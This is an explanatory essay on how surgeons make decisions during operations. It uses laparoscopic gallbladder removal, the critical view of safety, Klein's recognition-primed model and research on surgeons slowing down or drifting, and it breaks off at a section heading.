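# How surgeons make decisions during operations, and how to design AI that supports their judgement

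## Background: decisions during an operation and how they are studied

An intraoperative decision is a choice that a surgeon makes between the first incision and closure, such as whether to cut, stop, call for help or change the plan. Surgeons try to minimise these decisions by settling the diagnosis, the patient's preferences, the route of entry and whether to operate at all in the days or weeks beforehand. *Surgical Decision-Making*, a chapter in the online textbook *Neurosurgical Atlas*, describes experts who also rehearse each manoeuvre mentally. During the operation, surgeons must still respond to what the plan did not foresee, such as an artery in an unusual place, scar tissue that has joined two organs together, or sudden bleeding. They also make many small choices that nobody would write into a plan, about where to pull, how deep to go and when the view is good enough. According to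 the same chapter, experts may be consciously aware of only about 30% of the decisions they make during a procedure. Much of what researchers know about surgeons' decisions comes from asking surgeons about them, so it may leave out many of the decisions they make.

### Inside the operating room

The operating surgeon usually works with one or more assistants, often trainees. An anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious and watches breathing and circulation, a scrub nurse passes instruments, and another nurse fetches what the team needs. Some operations also involve other specialists. Neurosurgical Atlas' *Situation Awareness* describes a biopsy deep in the brainstem of a nine-year-old boy, in which an electrophysiologist tracks the signals passing along his nerves. Before taking the sample, the surgeon has the music turned down and asks whether those signals have changed. Each member of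 the team has only part of the information about the patient. If a vessel tears, the surgeon may see it without knowing how the patient is coping, while the anaesthetist may see only that the blood pressure is falling. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* makes the same observation and suggests that sharing such information selectively may improve decisions.

How much a surgeon can see and feel depends on the kind of operation. In open surgery, the surgeon looks directly at the tissue and handles it. In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the team inflates the abdomen with gas, passes a camera and long thin instruments through small cuts, and works from a picture on a screen. According to Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, the surgeon then loses depth perception, the freedom to change viewpoint, and active touch, which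 is the ability to feel the size, hardness and edges of something hidden from view. They thought the loss of touch was the most serious, although they did not measure its effect separately.

A doctor in a clinic can usually order a test and see the patient again. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes a banker with attacks of severe facial pain. An emergency physician suspected stress, a dentist replaced two fillings, and a root canal followed, but none of this helped. A neurologist then recognised a nerve disorder within five minutes. The mistakes were serious, but the patient went home between appointments, and each new doctor could reconsider the diagnosis. A surgeon has no such interval during an operation, because the patient is lying open under anaesthetic and bleeding hides the anatomy that the surgeon must see to stop it.

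Time pressure and irreversibility are separate. *Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon* distinguishes time-critical decisions, which a surgeon must make within seconds, from deliberative ones, such as how to handle an unexpected anatomical variant. It also distinguishes choices the surgeon can adjust later from final ones, such as dividing a critical structure. A sudden haemorrhage is urgent, but the most dangerous cut in a gallbladder operation is final and seldom urgent, so the surgeon usually has time to check before making it.

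### The running example: removing a gallbladder

Surgeons in the United States remove between 750,000 and a million gallbladders a year, mostly by keyhole surgery and mostly because of gallstones. The keyhole operation, called laparoscopic cholecystectomy, is the best-studied setting for the decisions discussed here.

The gallbladder is a small pouch under the liver that stores bile, a digestive fluid. Bile leaves the liver through the common hepatic duct. A side branch, the cystic duct, connects this duct to the gallbladder. Below the junction, the main duct is called the common bile duct and continues to the intestine. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon must close and cut the cystic duct and the cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder with blood. The main duct must stay intact because all the liver's bile drains through it. The critical area is the hepatocystic triangle, which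 lies between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the lower edge of the liver. It is filled with fat and fibrous tissue, which inflammation can turn into a solid scar.

Way and colleagues analysed 252 bile duct injuries, with unedited video for 22 of them. In the most common pattern, which made up 61% of the series, the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct. Adhesions hold the neck of the gallbladder against the common bile duct and hide the cystic duct behind it. When the surgeon pulls on the gallbladder, the common bile duct seems to run straight into its base, especially if the pull is upwards instead of sideways, which lines up the two ducts. As the surgeon clears the tissue around the common bile duct, it begins to move with the gallbladder, as a cystic duct would. The surgeon then deliberately clips and cuts it. Further up, the surgeon meets the main bile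 duct again, mistakes it for an adhesion or an extra duct, and cuts it a second time, removing a length of it with the gallbladder. Surgeons finished 188 of the 252 operations without suspecting any injury.

Bile duct injuries during gallbladder removal are rare. *Safe Cholecystectomy Multi Society Practice Guideline* (Brunt, Deziel and colleagues) reports major injuries in 0.15–0.36% of operations in recent large studies. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies and counted 18,259 injuries of all grades in 6.5 million operations, about 0.28%. A surgeon can therefore work for years without causing one. For the patient, an injury can mean repeated procedures, lasting illness and up to three times the risk of death.

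The main safeguard is the critical view of safety, the view of the cleared anatomy that a surgeon should obtain before cutting any duct or artery. The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), in *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries*, gives three criteria:

- The hepatocystic triangle is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
- The lowest third of the gallbladder is free of the liver, so that the surface it was attached to is visible.
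- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

The method works by elimination, so the surgeon does not have to expose the main bile duct. Once nothing else crosses the cleared space, the two remaining structures should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. SAGES also advises surgeons to check the view from the front and from behind, and to consider a brief pause before they clip or cut.

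The argument for the critical view is logically strong, but little data supports it. Brunt and colleagues recommend it on expert opinion because they found no study that compared it directly with other methods. When they pooled separate series, they found two injuries per million operations with the critical view and 1.5 per thousand with an older technique, but they rated this comparison as having a high risk of bias. The first figure also comes from only 5,446 operations, far too few to establish a rate that low. An Amsterdam series of 528 injuries is more persuasive, since the operative reports documented the critical view in only 33 of them. Burns and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the view and fewer injuries, but they had only four studies, and in one of these only 12.4% of operation notes described the view correctly. SAGES expects that definitive trials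 will probably never take place, because the injury is too rare.

Surgeons also obtain the view less often than readers of the guidelines might expect. Brunt and colleagues cite success in 90–95% of attempts at hospitals that had adopted the method. *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a study of 169 operation videos from Sichuan in 2021, looked at ordinary practice and found that surgeons obtained the view in only 18 of 99 operations without inflammation and 6 of 61 with it. Only 5 of the 105 surgeons who answered a questionnaire knew all three criteria without error.

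Even surgeons who know the rules well sometimes cannot achieve the critical view of safety. *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety* puts the failure rate at around 10% of cases and treats failure after a reasonable attempt as a warning in itself. The surgeon then has several other options, which Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky (2025) review in *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*.

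The easiest option is to call a second surgeon, who has not spent the past hour becoming convinced of one reading of the anatomy. Abdallah and colleagues cite an estimate that such help can prevent up to 18% of injuries caused by misidentification. The operating surgeon can also inject dye and take an X-ray of the ducts, which Brunt and colleagues strongly recommend when the anatomy is uncertain.

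The surgeon can also remove only part of the gallbladder, leaving the portion nearest the ducts to avoid cutting into the dangerous area. Bile often leaks afterwards. In one pooled analysis, it leaked in 42% of patients whose surgeon left the stump open and in 16.5% of those whose surgeon closed it, although new stones can form in a closed stump. If even partial removal looks unsafe, the surgeon can drain the gallbladder, stop, and try again at least six weeks later. One surgeon drained the gallbladder with a needle and stopped in 40 of 757 attempted operations, and later completed 29 of those 40 by keyhole surgery.

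Converting to open surgery gives better exposure and control of bleeding. However, it does not make the anatomy clearer, and surgeons who trained in the keyhole era may have little experience of the open operation. Guideline Central's *Prevention of Bile Duct Injury During Cholecystectomy* reports that the multi-society guideline makes no recommendation on converting to prevent injury, because the evidence is insufficient.

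### Classical and naturalistic accounts of a decision

How should a surgeon choose among these? Classical decision theory has a definite procedure. List the options, list the possible outcomes of each, estimate how probable each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, and choose the option with the highest expected utility:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome given option) × U(outcome)

Suppose a dissection has stalled and the surgeon can either carry on or settle for partial removal. On an invented scale, a complete, uneventful removal scores 100, a major duct injury scores 0, and partial removal averages 85, including the cases that leak. If q is the chance that carrying on will injure the duct, carrying on has an expected score of 100 × (1 − q), which is above 85 only when q is below 15%. The arithmetic is easy, but nobody at the operating table knows q, the score of 85 is debatable, and both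 may change within ten minutes.

Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly, in the opening chapter of the book by Klein and colleagues, call this picture the "decision event", in which one person with settled goals surveys a fixed set of alternatives and picks one. They contrast it with a fire in which a commander sees flames in a basement laundry chute and sends crews in to put them out from above. The crews report that the fire has already spread past them, and then smoke pours from the eaves. The commander calls a second unit, gives up on putting out the fire and orders a room-by-room search. Everyone gets out and the building is lost. The important change was in the goal, from saving the building to saving the people, and a table of options would fit it only awkwardly. A surgeon makes the same kind of change when they stop trying to remove the gallbladder and try instead to leave the patient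 unharmed.

Naturalistic decision making is the study of how experienced people make decisions in real work, under time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. According to Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, the field arose partly because laboratory experiments had shown by the 1980s that people do not follow the classical decision procedure, but had not shown what they do instead. Training methods and decision aids based on that procedure had also failed to improve decisions, and practitioners found them cumbersome. The US Army began to fund field research in the mid-1980s. The Navy took an interest after 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacker. In an account published by the USDA Forest Service, Klein recalls choosing to study urban fire commanders with about 20 years' experience, whereas earlier researchers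 had mostly asked college students about hypothetical options.

The field work changed the definition of a decision. For Klein, people make a decision whenever they commit to one course of action although another was plausible, whether or not they compared the two. By this definition, cutting a duct that looks obviously like the right one is a decision, though it would hardly count as one under the classical picture. Field researchers went on to study airline pilots, nurses and anaesthetists, and commonly found that they recognised a familiar kind of situation and acted on it. Surgery shares the conditions that drew these researchers to firefighting, and surgical educators have since adapted both the theory and ideas from aviation.

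The classical approach is still useful. Naturalistic research describes how experts decide but does not show that they decide well, and the surgeons in Way and colleagues' series also recognised a familiar situation. Probabilities and values are needed to judge, for example, how many false alarms are worth tolerating to avoid one injury.

### Terms and methods

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The engineer Mica Endsley set out this standard three-part definition in 1988. A surgeon does all three when she sees blood welling up, judges that it comes from the cystic artery and foresees that a hurried clip might catch the bile duct.

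Cognitive task analysis is any systematic method for finding out what a task requires people to notice, know and decide. *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy meet surgeon information needs?* used it with kidney surgeons, asking which steps they found hard and which cues and strategies they relied on.

The critical decision method is an interview in which an expert retells a difficult case and answers questions about the cues, goals and options at each decision. Because it starts from a real event, it tends to bring out details that experts would leave out when answering a general question. It still depends on what the expert noticed at the time and can remember.

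Grounded theory is a qualitative method for building a model from interviews and field notes. Researchers repeatedly compare cases and revise their categories as new cases come in, instead of testing a hypothesis fixed beforehand. The model can show what kinds of decision occur and how they connect, but not how common each kind is.

Surgical AI here means software that interprets live video or other data, such as scans and vital signs, during an operation. It does not include risk calculators that doctors use beforehand or programs that score recordings afterwards. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, which ran during three gallbladder removals in Strasbourg. The software identified the stage of the operation, the instruments and the anatomy, and assessed the critical view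 of safety, at about 60 frames a second and without malfunctioning. The trial showed that software could keep pace with an operation, but it could not test whether the software would change a decision, because the researchers did not show its output to the surgeons.

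## How surgeons choose what to do next

Gary Klein based his model of expert choice on interviews with fire commanders. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by Klein's training company, ShadowBox Training, describes the first interview. The fire chief told Klein that it would be short, because "I don't make decisions," and said that he just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that nobody had written it down.

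### The recognition-primed model

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about 32 difficult incidents. Officers first described each incident in full. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and went back over every point at which the officer could have acted differently, 156 in all. At 127 of these points (81%), the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew the usual response. Officers weighed options against each other at 18 points and had to invent a response at 11. They made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute.

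Klein and his co-workers called the dominant pattern a recognition-primed decision. An expert recognises the situation as a familiar type and takes the first workable action it suggests, without comparing options. The type is usually a composite of many cases. Fire officers, for example, had merged hundreds of fires into a general idea of how such fires behave. The researchers found only three examples of officers reasoning from a particular earlier incident, though they had expected officers to reason this way. In one, an officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back.

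Recognising the type of situation gives the expert cues to watch, expectations about what will happen, realistic goals and a likely action, all at once. In the laundry-chute fire, the commander thought the fire was just starting to climb a vertical shaft. The cue to watch was how far up it had spread, he expected his crews to get above it in time, his goal was to put it out, and the usual action was to send in hoses from above. When the crews' report contradicted that expectation, he recognised a different type of fire, with its own goal and usual action.

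If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out the action before doing it, which Klein calls mental simulation. At one car crash, firefighters were shouting for hydraulic cutters to free an unconscious driver. The rescue commander noticed that the roof supports had already snapped. He pictured the crew pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, went through the sequence at least twice, found no problem and gave the order.

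When the simulation does reveal a problem, the expert adjusts the action, or drops it and considers the next most typical one. Another commander considered four options this way in under a minute, without comparing any of them with each other. He had to secure a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging from the supports of a road sign. The standard harness fastened from the front, but she was face down, and turning her would have endangered her and the crew. A rescue strap had the same drawback, and he could not think of a simple enough way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which could be fastened from behind, and sent for it.

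Klein uses Herbert Simon's word "satisficing" to describe how an expert takes the first option that seems good enough and may never think of the best one. In the rescue, the commander chose a belt made for a firefighter in a heavy coat, and the woman slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that a simple rope would have been better.

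In Klein and colleagues' 1993 book, the model has three variants:

- **Simple match:** the expert recognises the situation and acts.
- **Developing a course of action:** the expert recognises the situation, but simulates the action first and changes it if necessary.
- **Complex strategy:** the situation is unfamiliar or breaks the expert's expectations, so the expert looks for more information and reassesses it before choosing.

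Expectations matter most in the third variant. One fire officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. The researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally would. Surgeons do something similar when they slow down, shifting from automatic to effortful attention.

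The 81% figure depends heavily on what counts as a decision. Officers rarely saw any alternatives, so the interviewers asked what mistake a novice might have made, and sometimes suggested the alternative themselves. At many of the 156 decision points, the officer had therefore not been aware of making a choice, which raises the share of decisions attributed to recognition. Officers might also have compared options without being aware of it. Klein accepts that he cannot disprove this, but thinks the burden of proof lies with those who believe it. He adds that people are unlikely to be able to compare options analytically in under a minute. That is a good argument against the full classical procedure, but a weaker one against a quick, rough comparison of two options.

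Later counts, which Klein and colleagues set beside the first, were lower:

| Group | Decisions counted | Recognition-primed |
|---|---|---|
| Urban fire commanders (the original study) | All, including trivial ones | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders (second study) | Non-routine command decisions | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders (second study) | Non-routine command decisions | 46% |
| Forest-fire commanders | Firefighting decisions (56%) and organisational ones (39%) | 51% |
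| Tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training | Non-routine decisions | 42% |
| Design engineers without time pressure | Difficult cases | 60% |

The coders classed a decision as analytical if they saw any sign that someone had compared two options, so these figures may understate how often people relied on recognition. Klein concludes that recognition is more likely when people are experienced, short of time and working in unstable conditions. Comparison is more likely when the information is abstract or numerical, when the interested parties disagree, or when someone will have to justify the choice. A stalled gallbladder operation combines both kinds of conditions, because the surgeon is experienced but usually has a few minutes to think and will have to explain the outcome to the patient.

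### Four strategies in one difficult gallbladder

Flin, Youngson and Yule applied Klein's model to surgery in *How do surgeons make intraoperative decisions?* (2007) and added three other strategies: following a rule, comparing options and creating a new solution. Very few studies had examined surgeons' thinking during operations, so they drew largely on research in other safety-critical occupations and offered the four as strategies that surgeons "may use". Neurosurgical Atlas has since presented the same four more firmly, as processes that studies have identified.

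In a hypothetical operation on a badly inflamed gallbladder, a small artery starts to bleed while the surgeon is clearing the hepatocystic triangle. She presses on it with gauze and waits for the bleeding to slow, as it has many times before. This is a recognition-primed decision, one triggered by a familiar pattern. It takes seconds and very little attention. Because it needs no active analysis, a surgeon can still make it when tired or stressed.

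Recognition fails when the surgeon misidentifies what they see, for example by mistaking the common bile duct for the cystic duct. It also fails when the surgeon lacks the experience to foresee what an action will lead to. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* describes experienced and inexperienced surgeons both pressing on a bleeding vessel first, but the less experienced surgeon is then likely to try to stitch or clamp it immediately. Doing that to this bleeding artery would endanger the bile duct.

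The bleeding stops, and the surgeon uncovers a tube that looks like the cystic duct. The rule now is that she must not clip or cut anything until she has the critical view of safety. Surgeons turn to a rule when a procedure already exists for the situation. Following the rule takes less thought than working out an answer, but she still has to remember it and check each condition. She may remember it wrongly, as most of the surgeons in the Sichuan survey did, or believe that she has met a condition when she has not.

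Rules and recognition are hard to separate because a surgeon has to recognize when a rule applies. The fire researchers looked for decisions made purely by rule and found none. "Get out if the roof is about to collapse" is useless to someone who cannot tell when a roof is about to collapse, and officers learned to tell by walking on many roofs. Rules also may not cover every case. Neurosurgical Atlas gives them only a small part in neurosurgery because patients' anatomy varies too much. In the example, scar tissue prevents the surgeon from freeing the lowest third of the gallbladder, so the rule forbids her to cut, but she still has to decide what to do instead.

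She could call a colleague, take an X-ray, remove part of the gallbladder, drain it and stop, or convert to open surgery. No single action stands out and the patient is stable, so she compares the options. This takes minutes and most of her attention, because she must keep several possible outcomes in mind. She will probably simplify the comparison. The few fire commanders who compared options considered only one or a few factors, such as time and risk. Similarly, she might weigh only the risk of a duct injury now against the risk of a bile leak later.

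Stress and fatigue can make this strategy especially hard to use. According to Neurosurgical Atlas, they can cause tunnel vision, which makes the surgeon overlook possible approaches, and reduce the working memory she needs to choose between them. She may also give too much weight to the hour she has already spent on the original plan. If the artery starts bleeding again, a long comparison becomes dangerous in itself.

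Suppose she chooses partial removal, and then finds that the gallbladder wall is too soft to hold a stitch. She has never faced this before, but she remembers that surgeons patch perforated ulcers with omentum, the fatty apron that hangs over the bowel, and wonders whether it would plug the opening here. This is creative decision making, which begins when a surgeon has no familiar response, rule or ready set of options. It takes more time and thought than the other strategies, and she has no experience from which to judge what could go wrong. The 2007 paper, as quoted in an essay on Doximity, a network for physicians, predicts that surgeons will use this strategy infrequently when time pressure and risk are high. A large departure from standard practice may also go beyond what the patient agreed to.

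McMaster University's summary of a study of surgeons' divergent thinking reports that junior trainees were more creative than experienced surgeons, and suggests that standard procedures may erode creativity. But experienced surgeons also need to invent less, since a surgeon who had plugged a stump with omentum before, for example, would recognise the situation and do it again.

### What surgeons report

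Pauley, Flin and colleagues (2011), in *Surgeons' intraoperative decision making and risk management*, tested these ideas on surgeons. They interviewed 24 consultants, who are senior, fully trained surgeons, using the critical decision method, in which the consultants recalled operations and selected important decisions from them. The consultants had made 46% of the key decisions rapidly and intuitively, and 50% by comparing courses of action. With one key decision per surgeon, that is 11 and 12 out of 24, leaving one for any other strategy. Rule-following and invention therefore hardly appear, although surgeons may follow many rules without counting it as an important decision.

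Pauley and colleagues found no link between a surgeon's strategy and the type of surgery (keyhole or open), whether the surgery was planned or an emergency, how much time pressure the surgeon felt, or the threats in the situation. The time pressure result is surprising because Klein's research links time pressure to recognition. *Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon* also associates time-critical choices with pattern recognition, and irreversible ones with careful deliberation.

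However, 24 decisions are too few to settle the matter, and Pauley and colleagues could have missed quite a strong effect. If 8 of the 11 intuitive decisions had been urgent but only 4 of the 12 deliberate ones, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would have given a p-value of about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

To manage risk, the surgeons looked for threats and judged what impact those threats would have. Their own tolerance for risk also affected their decisions, and Pauley and colleagues concluded that personality appears to influence both this tolerance and the choice of strategy. That is plausible, but interviews about different operations are weak evidence for it, because a surgeon who seems bold may just have had an easier case.

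### Why half the decisions look deliberate

The choice of cases probably explains part of the gap between surgeons and fire commanders. A surgeon asked for an important decision will tend to pick one that took some thought over the many small ones. The fire researchers also chose difficult incidents and still found 81% recognition, but they counted about five decisions per incident, including trivial ones. When researchers counted only non-routine command decisions, the figure for experts fell to 58%. The surgeons' figure of 46% comes from a sample of 24 and has a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 65%, which includes 58% but not 81%.

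Retelling a case may also make the surgeon's decisions sound more deliberate than they were. People who explain a choice tend to mention what they rejected, even if they barely considered it at the time. Retelling can also make a decision sound less deliberate than it was, because a choice that turned out well can seem obvious afterwards. Interviews alone cannot show which effect is larger.

Some of the surgeons' deliberation is probably real. A surgeon can often pause a stalled dissection for a few minutes, whereas a fire grows while the commander thinks. Fire commanders also deliberated more when they had time and lacked experience. One fire in the original study, at an oil pumping station, lasted almost a week and was unlike anything the local officers had handled. They compared options at 8 of its 22 decision points, almost always in a group. Commanders at all the other incidents did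 so at 10 of 134. Surgeons are in a similar position to the local officers when they face an unfamiliar problem with a stable patient and a colleague to consult. Pauley and colleagues' percentages cover only the key decisions in an operation, so recognition may still guide most of the smaller ones.

The division into two modes may be too sharp. *Clinical decision making* (Crebbin, Beasley and Watters, 2013) places intuition and analysis at opposite ends of a continuum, and describes surgeons as usually combining the two in proportions that depend on the complexity of the situation and their own expertise. Rules do not need a separate category, because an expert may choose a rule by recognising a pattern or by analysing the problem. In the gallbladder example, the surgeon recognised a dangerous dissection, applied a rule and compared ways out, all within a few minutes. A researcher could label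 that episode intuitive or analytical depending on which part the surgeon described in most detail.

Crebbin and colleagues apply this idea to choosing a treatment, preparing for an operation and reviewing progress during it. They present their models as exploratory, to help surgeons understand and teach decision making, so the continuum is a way to interpret the evidence, not a measurement. Interviews with expert clinicians in a neighbouring field support it. *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients* reports how these clinicians decide whether an injured patient needs blood before reaching hospital. It calls the resulting theme "recognition-primed analysis" because the theme included experience and the interpretation of cues as well as guidelines and the expectations of the group.

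People seem to decide more intuitively as they gain surgical experience. The review *Neuromonitoring Correlates of Expertise Level in Surgical Performers* found one brain-imaging study of surgical decisions. Medical students, residents (surgeons in training) and senior surgeons watched videos of gallbladder removals and considered the next step. When the video did not state the step, the students showed more activity than the other two groups in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that becomes more active under uncertainty. No group showed this activity when the video stated the step. The reviewers infer that residents and senior surgeons recognised what to do, while students had to work it out. However, brain activity is only indirect evidence of how people decide, and watching a video carries none of the risk of operating.

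### The decision to convert

In *Using Videotaped Cases to Elicit Perceptual Expertise in Laparoscopic Surgery*, Dominguez, Flach and colleagues (1996) interviewed 20 surgeons using video of a difficult keyhole gallbladder removal. Giving every surgeon the same case avoided one weakness of recall interviews. Staff surgeons, the experts in the sample, decided to convert to open surgery less often than residents did. The staff surgeons also noticed meaningful cues more often and were more likely to make specific predictions and inferences about the patient's disease.

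This fits Klein's model well. Both groups saw the same picture, but the experts recognised more in it and so had clearer expectations about what would happen next. Such cues, together with accepted surgical methods, gave surgeons the confidence to continue with keyhole surgery when there was a risk.

All the surgeons, to varying extents, also thought it important to monitor whether events had gone outside their personal "comfort boundary". This means judging whether the operation is still within their own abilities, which is separate from judging which option is best. The right answer can differ between two surgeons looking at the same anatomy, so a resident who converts early may be judging their own limits correctly. The study cannot show whether the experts or the residents made the better choice for the patient, because they were all watching someone else's operation.

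Switching from keyhole to open surgery partway through an operation is no longer the "safe" alternative it once was, as surgeons have lost practice in open surgery, according to *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy after a quarter century* (2012). A surgeon who reaches the limit of their comfort in a keyhole operation may now be no more comfortable with the open one.

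## How surgeons notice that routine no longer fits

A surgeon who can both recognise familiar situations and reason through unfamiliar ones still has to know when to switch. *Slowing down when you should* (2007), a review of research on expertise, attention and situation awareness, proposes that a critical part of expertise is working automatically through much of a task and moving to effortful analysis when necessary. Earlier work in medical education had mostly described what experts know and how they analyse problems. Carol-anne Moulton, a surgeon at the University of Toronto who helped coin the phrase "slowing down when you should", later studied this switch in surgeons.

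Surgeons need automaticity, because if every knot took conscious thought, they would have little attention left for the anatomy. *Determining the Effect of External Stressors and Cognitive Distraction on Microsurgical Skills* gives this as the reason stress and distraction barely affected consultants' accuracy in a microsurgery test. But *The medical pause* (Lee, Szulewski and colleagues, 2021) points out that surgeons may use the spare attention either to watch for trouble or to chat and listen to the radio.

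Research on chess supports the idea that experts switch between recognition and deliberation as needed. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compared 20 grandmasters' games at an average of three minutes a move with their games against the same opponents at 7.5 seconds a move. The average loss from their errors, as scored by a chess program, nearly doubled in the faster games, from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn per move. The faster pace should have hurt them little if they had relied almost entirely on recognition. In an earlier experiment described in the paper, strong players kept the first move they had thought of in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of difficult ones. Chess players know that every turn calls for a decision, however, while a surgeon in the middle of a dissection may first have to notice that there is a decision to make.

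### What makes surgeons slow down

For *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (2010), Moulton, Regehr and colleagues interviewed 28 surgeons from various specialties at four academic medical centres for an hour each. Between 2007 and 2009 they also watched five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons for 147 hours over 29 operations. They analysed the transcripts and field notes using grounded theory. Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010) adds that the researchers chose surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgement and interviewed eight of them again.

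*'Slowing Down When You Should'* (Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, 2010) divides the triggers for slowing down that surgeons described in interviews into two kinds, proactively planned and situationally responsive. Before the operation, surgeons plan to slow down at some points, either because the procedure always includes a delicate step, such as tying the vessels at the top of the thyroid gland, or because this patient's scan shows something abnormal. They slow down at other points because of something unexpected, such as a tumour stuck to the tissue around it.

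In gallbladder removal, the brief pause that SAGES advises before clipping or cutting is a planned moment to slow down, while sudden bleeding in the hepatocystic triangle triggers an unplanned one. Unplanned moments are harder because the surgeon has to notice a cue while working more or less automatically, rather than mainly remember a plan. The surgeons said that fatigue and confidence influence whether they slow down.

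### Four forms of slowing down

"Slowing down" means a shift of attention, though the surgeon's hands may keep moving at the same pace. Moulton and colleagues distinguished four forms, ranging from barely visible to obvious. Surgeons do not pass through them in order.

The subtlest response is fine-tuning, in which the surgeon attends to a minor event while still operating and perhaps chatting. A surgeon who is focusing more intently drops out of the conversation but lets everyone else carry on. Clark (2010), in *4 Signs of Surgeons' Inattention in the OR*, quotes an example of this from the researchers' observations of a Whipple procedure, an operation to remove the head of the pancreas. The surgical fellow, a qualified surgeon in specialist training, had just divided the bile duct and was chatting while U2 played. The surgeon noticed some bleeding, stopped talking and concentrated on what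 they had just cut. The fellow went on chatting, and the resident and medical student nodded to the music.

Sometimes the surgeon removes distractions by turning off the music, asking for quiet or sending visitors out. In one operation, a resident was telling the team a funny story when a large vein in the liver opened. The surgeon asked her to wait a minute, but she soon started again, and he repeated himself with some irritation.

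The most extreme form is stopping. A surgeon may plan a stop to check that the staff and equipment are ready for a critical phase, or may stop when unsure, to look at the scans or ask a colleague. One surgeon saw unusual anatomy while a fellow was cutting through the liver. He put his hand in the way, looked up and closed his eyes for a few seconds. When the researcher asked what he had been thinking, he half-jokingly said he had been looking at "the textbook on the ceiling".

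Each of these forms is a way of paying more attention, though Clark's headline mistakenly calls them signs of inattention. The mistake is understandable, because the signs can be slight. One surgeon told the researchers that he might just sweat a little or look less happy. Another said that good nurses notice the change but residents may not. Moulton and colleagues think this may be one reason some trainees "plow through procedures", having never noticed their teachers' subtler adjustments.

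In group interviews for *Managing complexity in the operating room*, surgeons said they tried to ignore noise and stay inside a "bell jar", and spoke up only if they were losing focus. This is close to what Moulton and colleagues call focusing more intently and removing distractions. The similarity makes it less likely that their categories apply only to a few surgeons in Toronto, although the evidence is still surgeons' own accounts of what they do.

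### Drifting

Drifting means failing to shift to effortful attention when the situation calls for it. In one case the researchers observed, the surgeon carefully freed an artery that ran in an abnormal position near the bile duct, then helped the fellow through a more routine part of the operation while they chatted. When he returned to the bile duct about 30 minutes later, he forgot about the artery, although he had recognised the danger earlier. He passed an instrument around the duct and tied off the artery with it. He explained that this step was normally routine and admitted that the conversation had distracted him.

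Many of the surgeons objected to the idea that they ever operate on autopilot, saying that they always keep some watch on the situation in the background. Moulton and colleagues partly agree. They describe automatic work as either attentive, as in fine-tuning, or inattentive, as in drifting. The danger comes from losing this background watch, because the surgeon will then miss the cue that should make them slow down.

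Surgeons may also be poor judges of their own mental habits. One expert interviewed for *Do expert surgeons use mental skills to improve their surgical performance?* at first denied using mental skills, then described routinely blocking out distractions. A surgeon who sincerely denies drifting could be similarly mistaken.

One surgeon in the Toronto research said that bile duct injuries "always happen in easy gall bladders". He was explaining an injury in an easy case, during which the team had been chatting and had been less diligent than they should have been. His remark shows why a surgeon should not relax completely when an operation is going well, but it does not show that easy operations are riskier. Most injuries could occur in easy cases simply because there are more of them. If nine in ten gallbladders were easy and a difficult one carried three times the risk of injury, easy cases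 would still account for three-quarters of all injuries.

Many things can keep surgeons from slowing down when they should. In preliminary interviews, Leung and Moulton (2010, *Contextualizing the Use of Heuristics and Biases*) found that time pressure, distraction and fatigue leave surgeons less spare attention and encourage mental shortcuts. Ego, confidence and the opinion of colleagues can also discourage a surgeon from admitting that something looks wrong.

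Drifting is difficult to study because, as Moulton and colleagues acknowledge, an error is often the only evidence of it. Nobody can count the times when a surgeon drifted and nothing happened. The reasoning can also become circular if researchers take an injury as proof that the surgeon should have slowed down, then use the failure to slow down to explain the injury. Many of the surgeons in Way and colleagues' series may have been concentrating hard on the duct they cut, but they had misidentified it, and paying more attention to the same misleading view might not have prevented the error.

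Slowing down is not always right. Lee and colleagues write that there may be no time to pause in an emergency caesarean section, for example, and that one person's pause can interrupt the rest of the team. In other situations a very short pause may be enough. They cite evidence that trained teams can improve their performance in an emergency with a ten-second timeout.

### Ten experts watching the same operations

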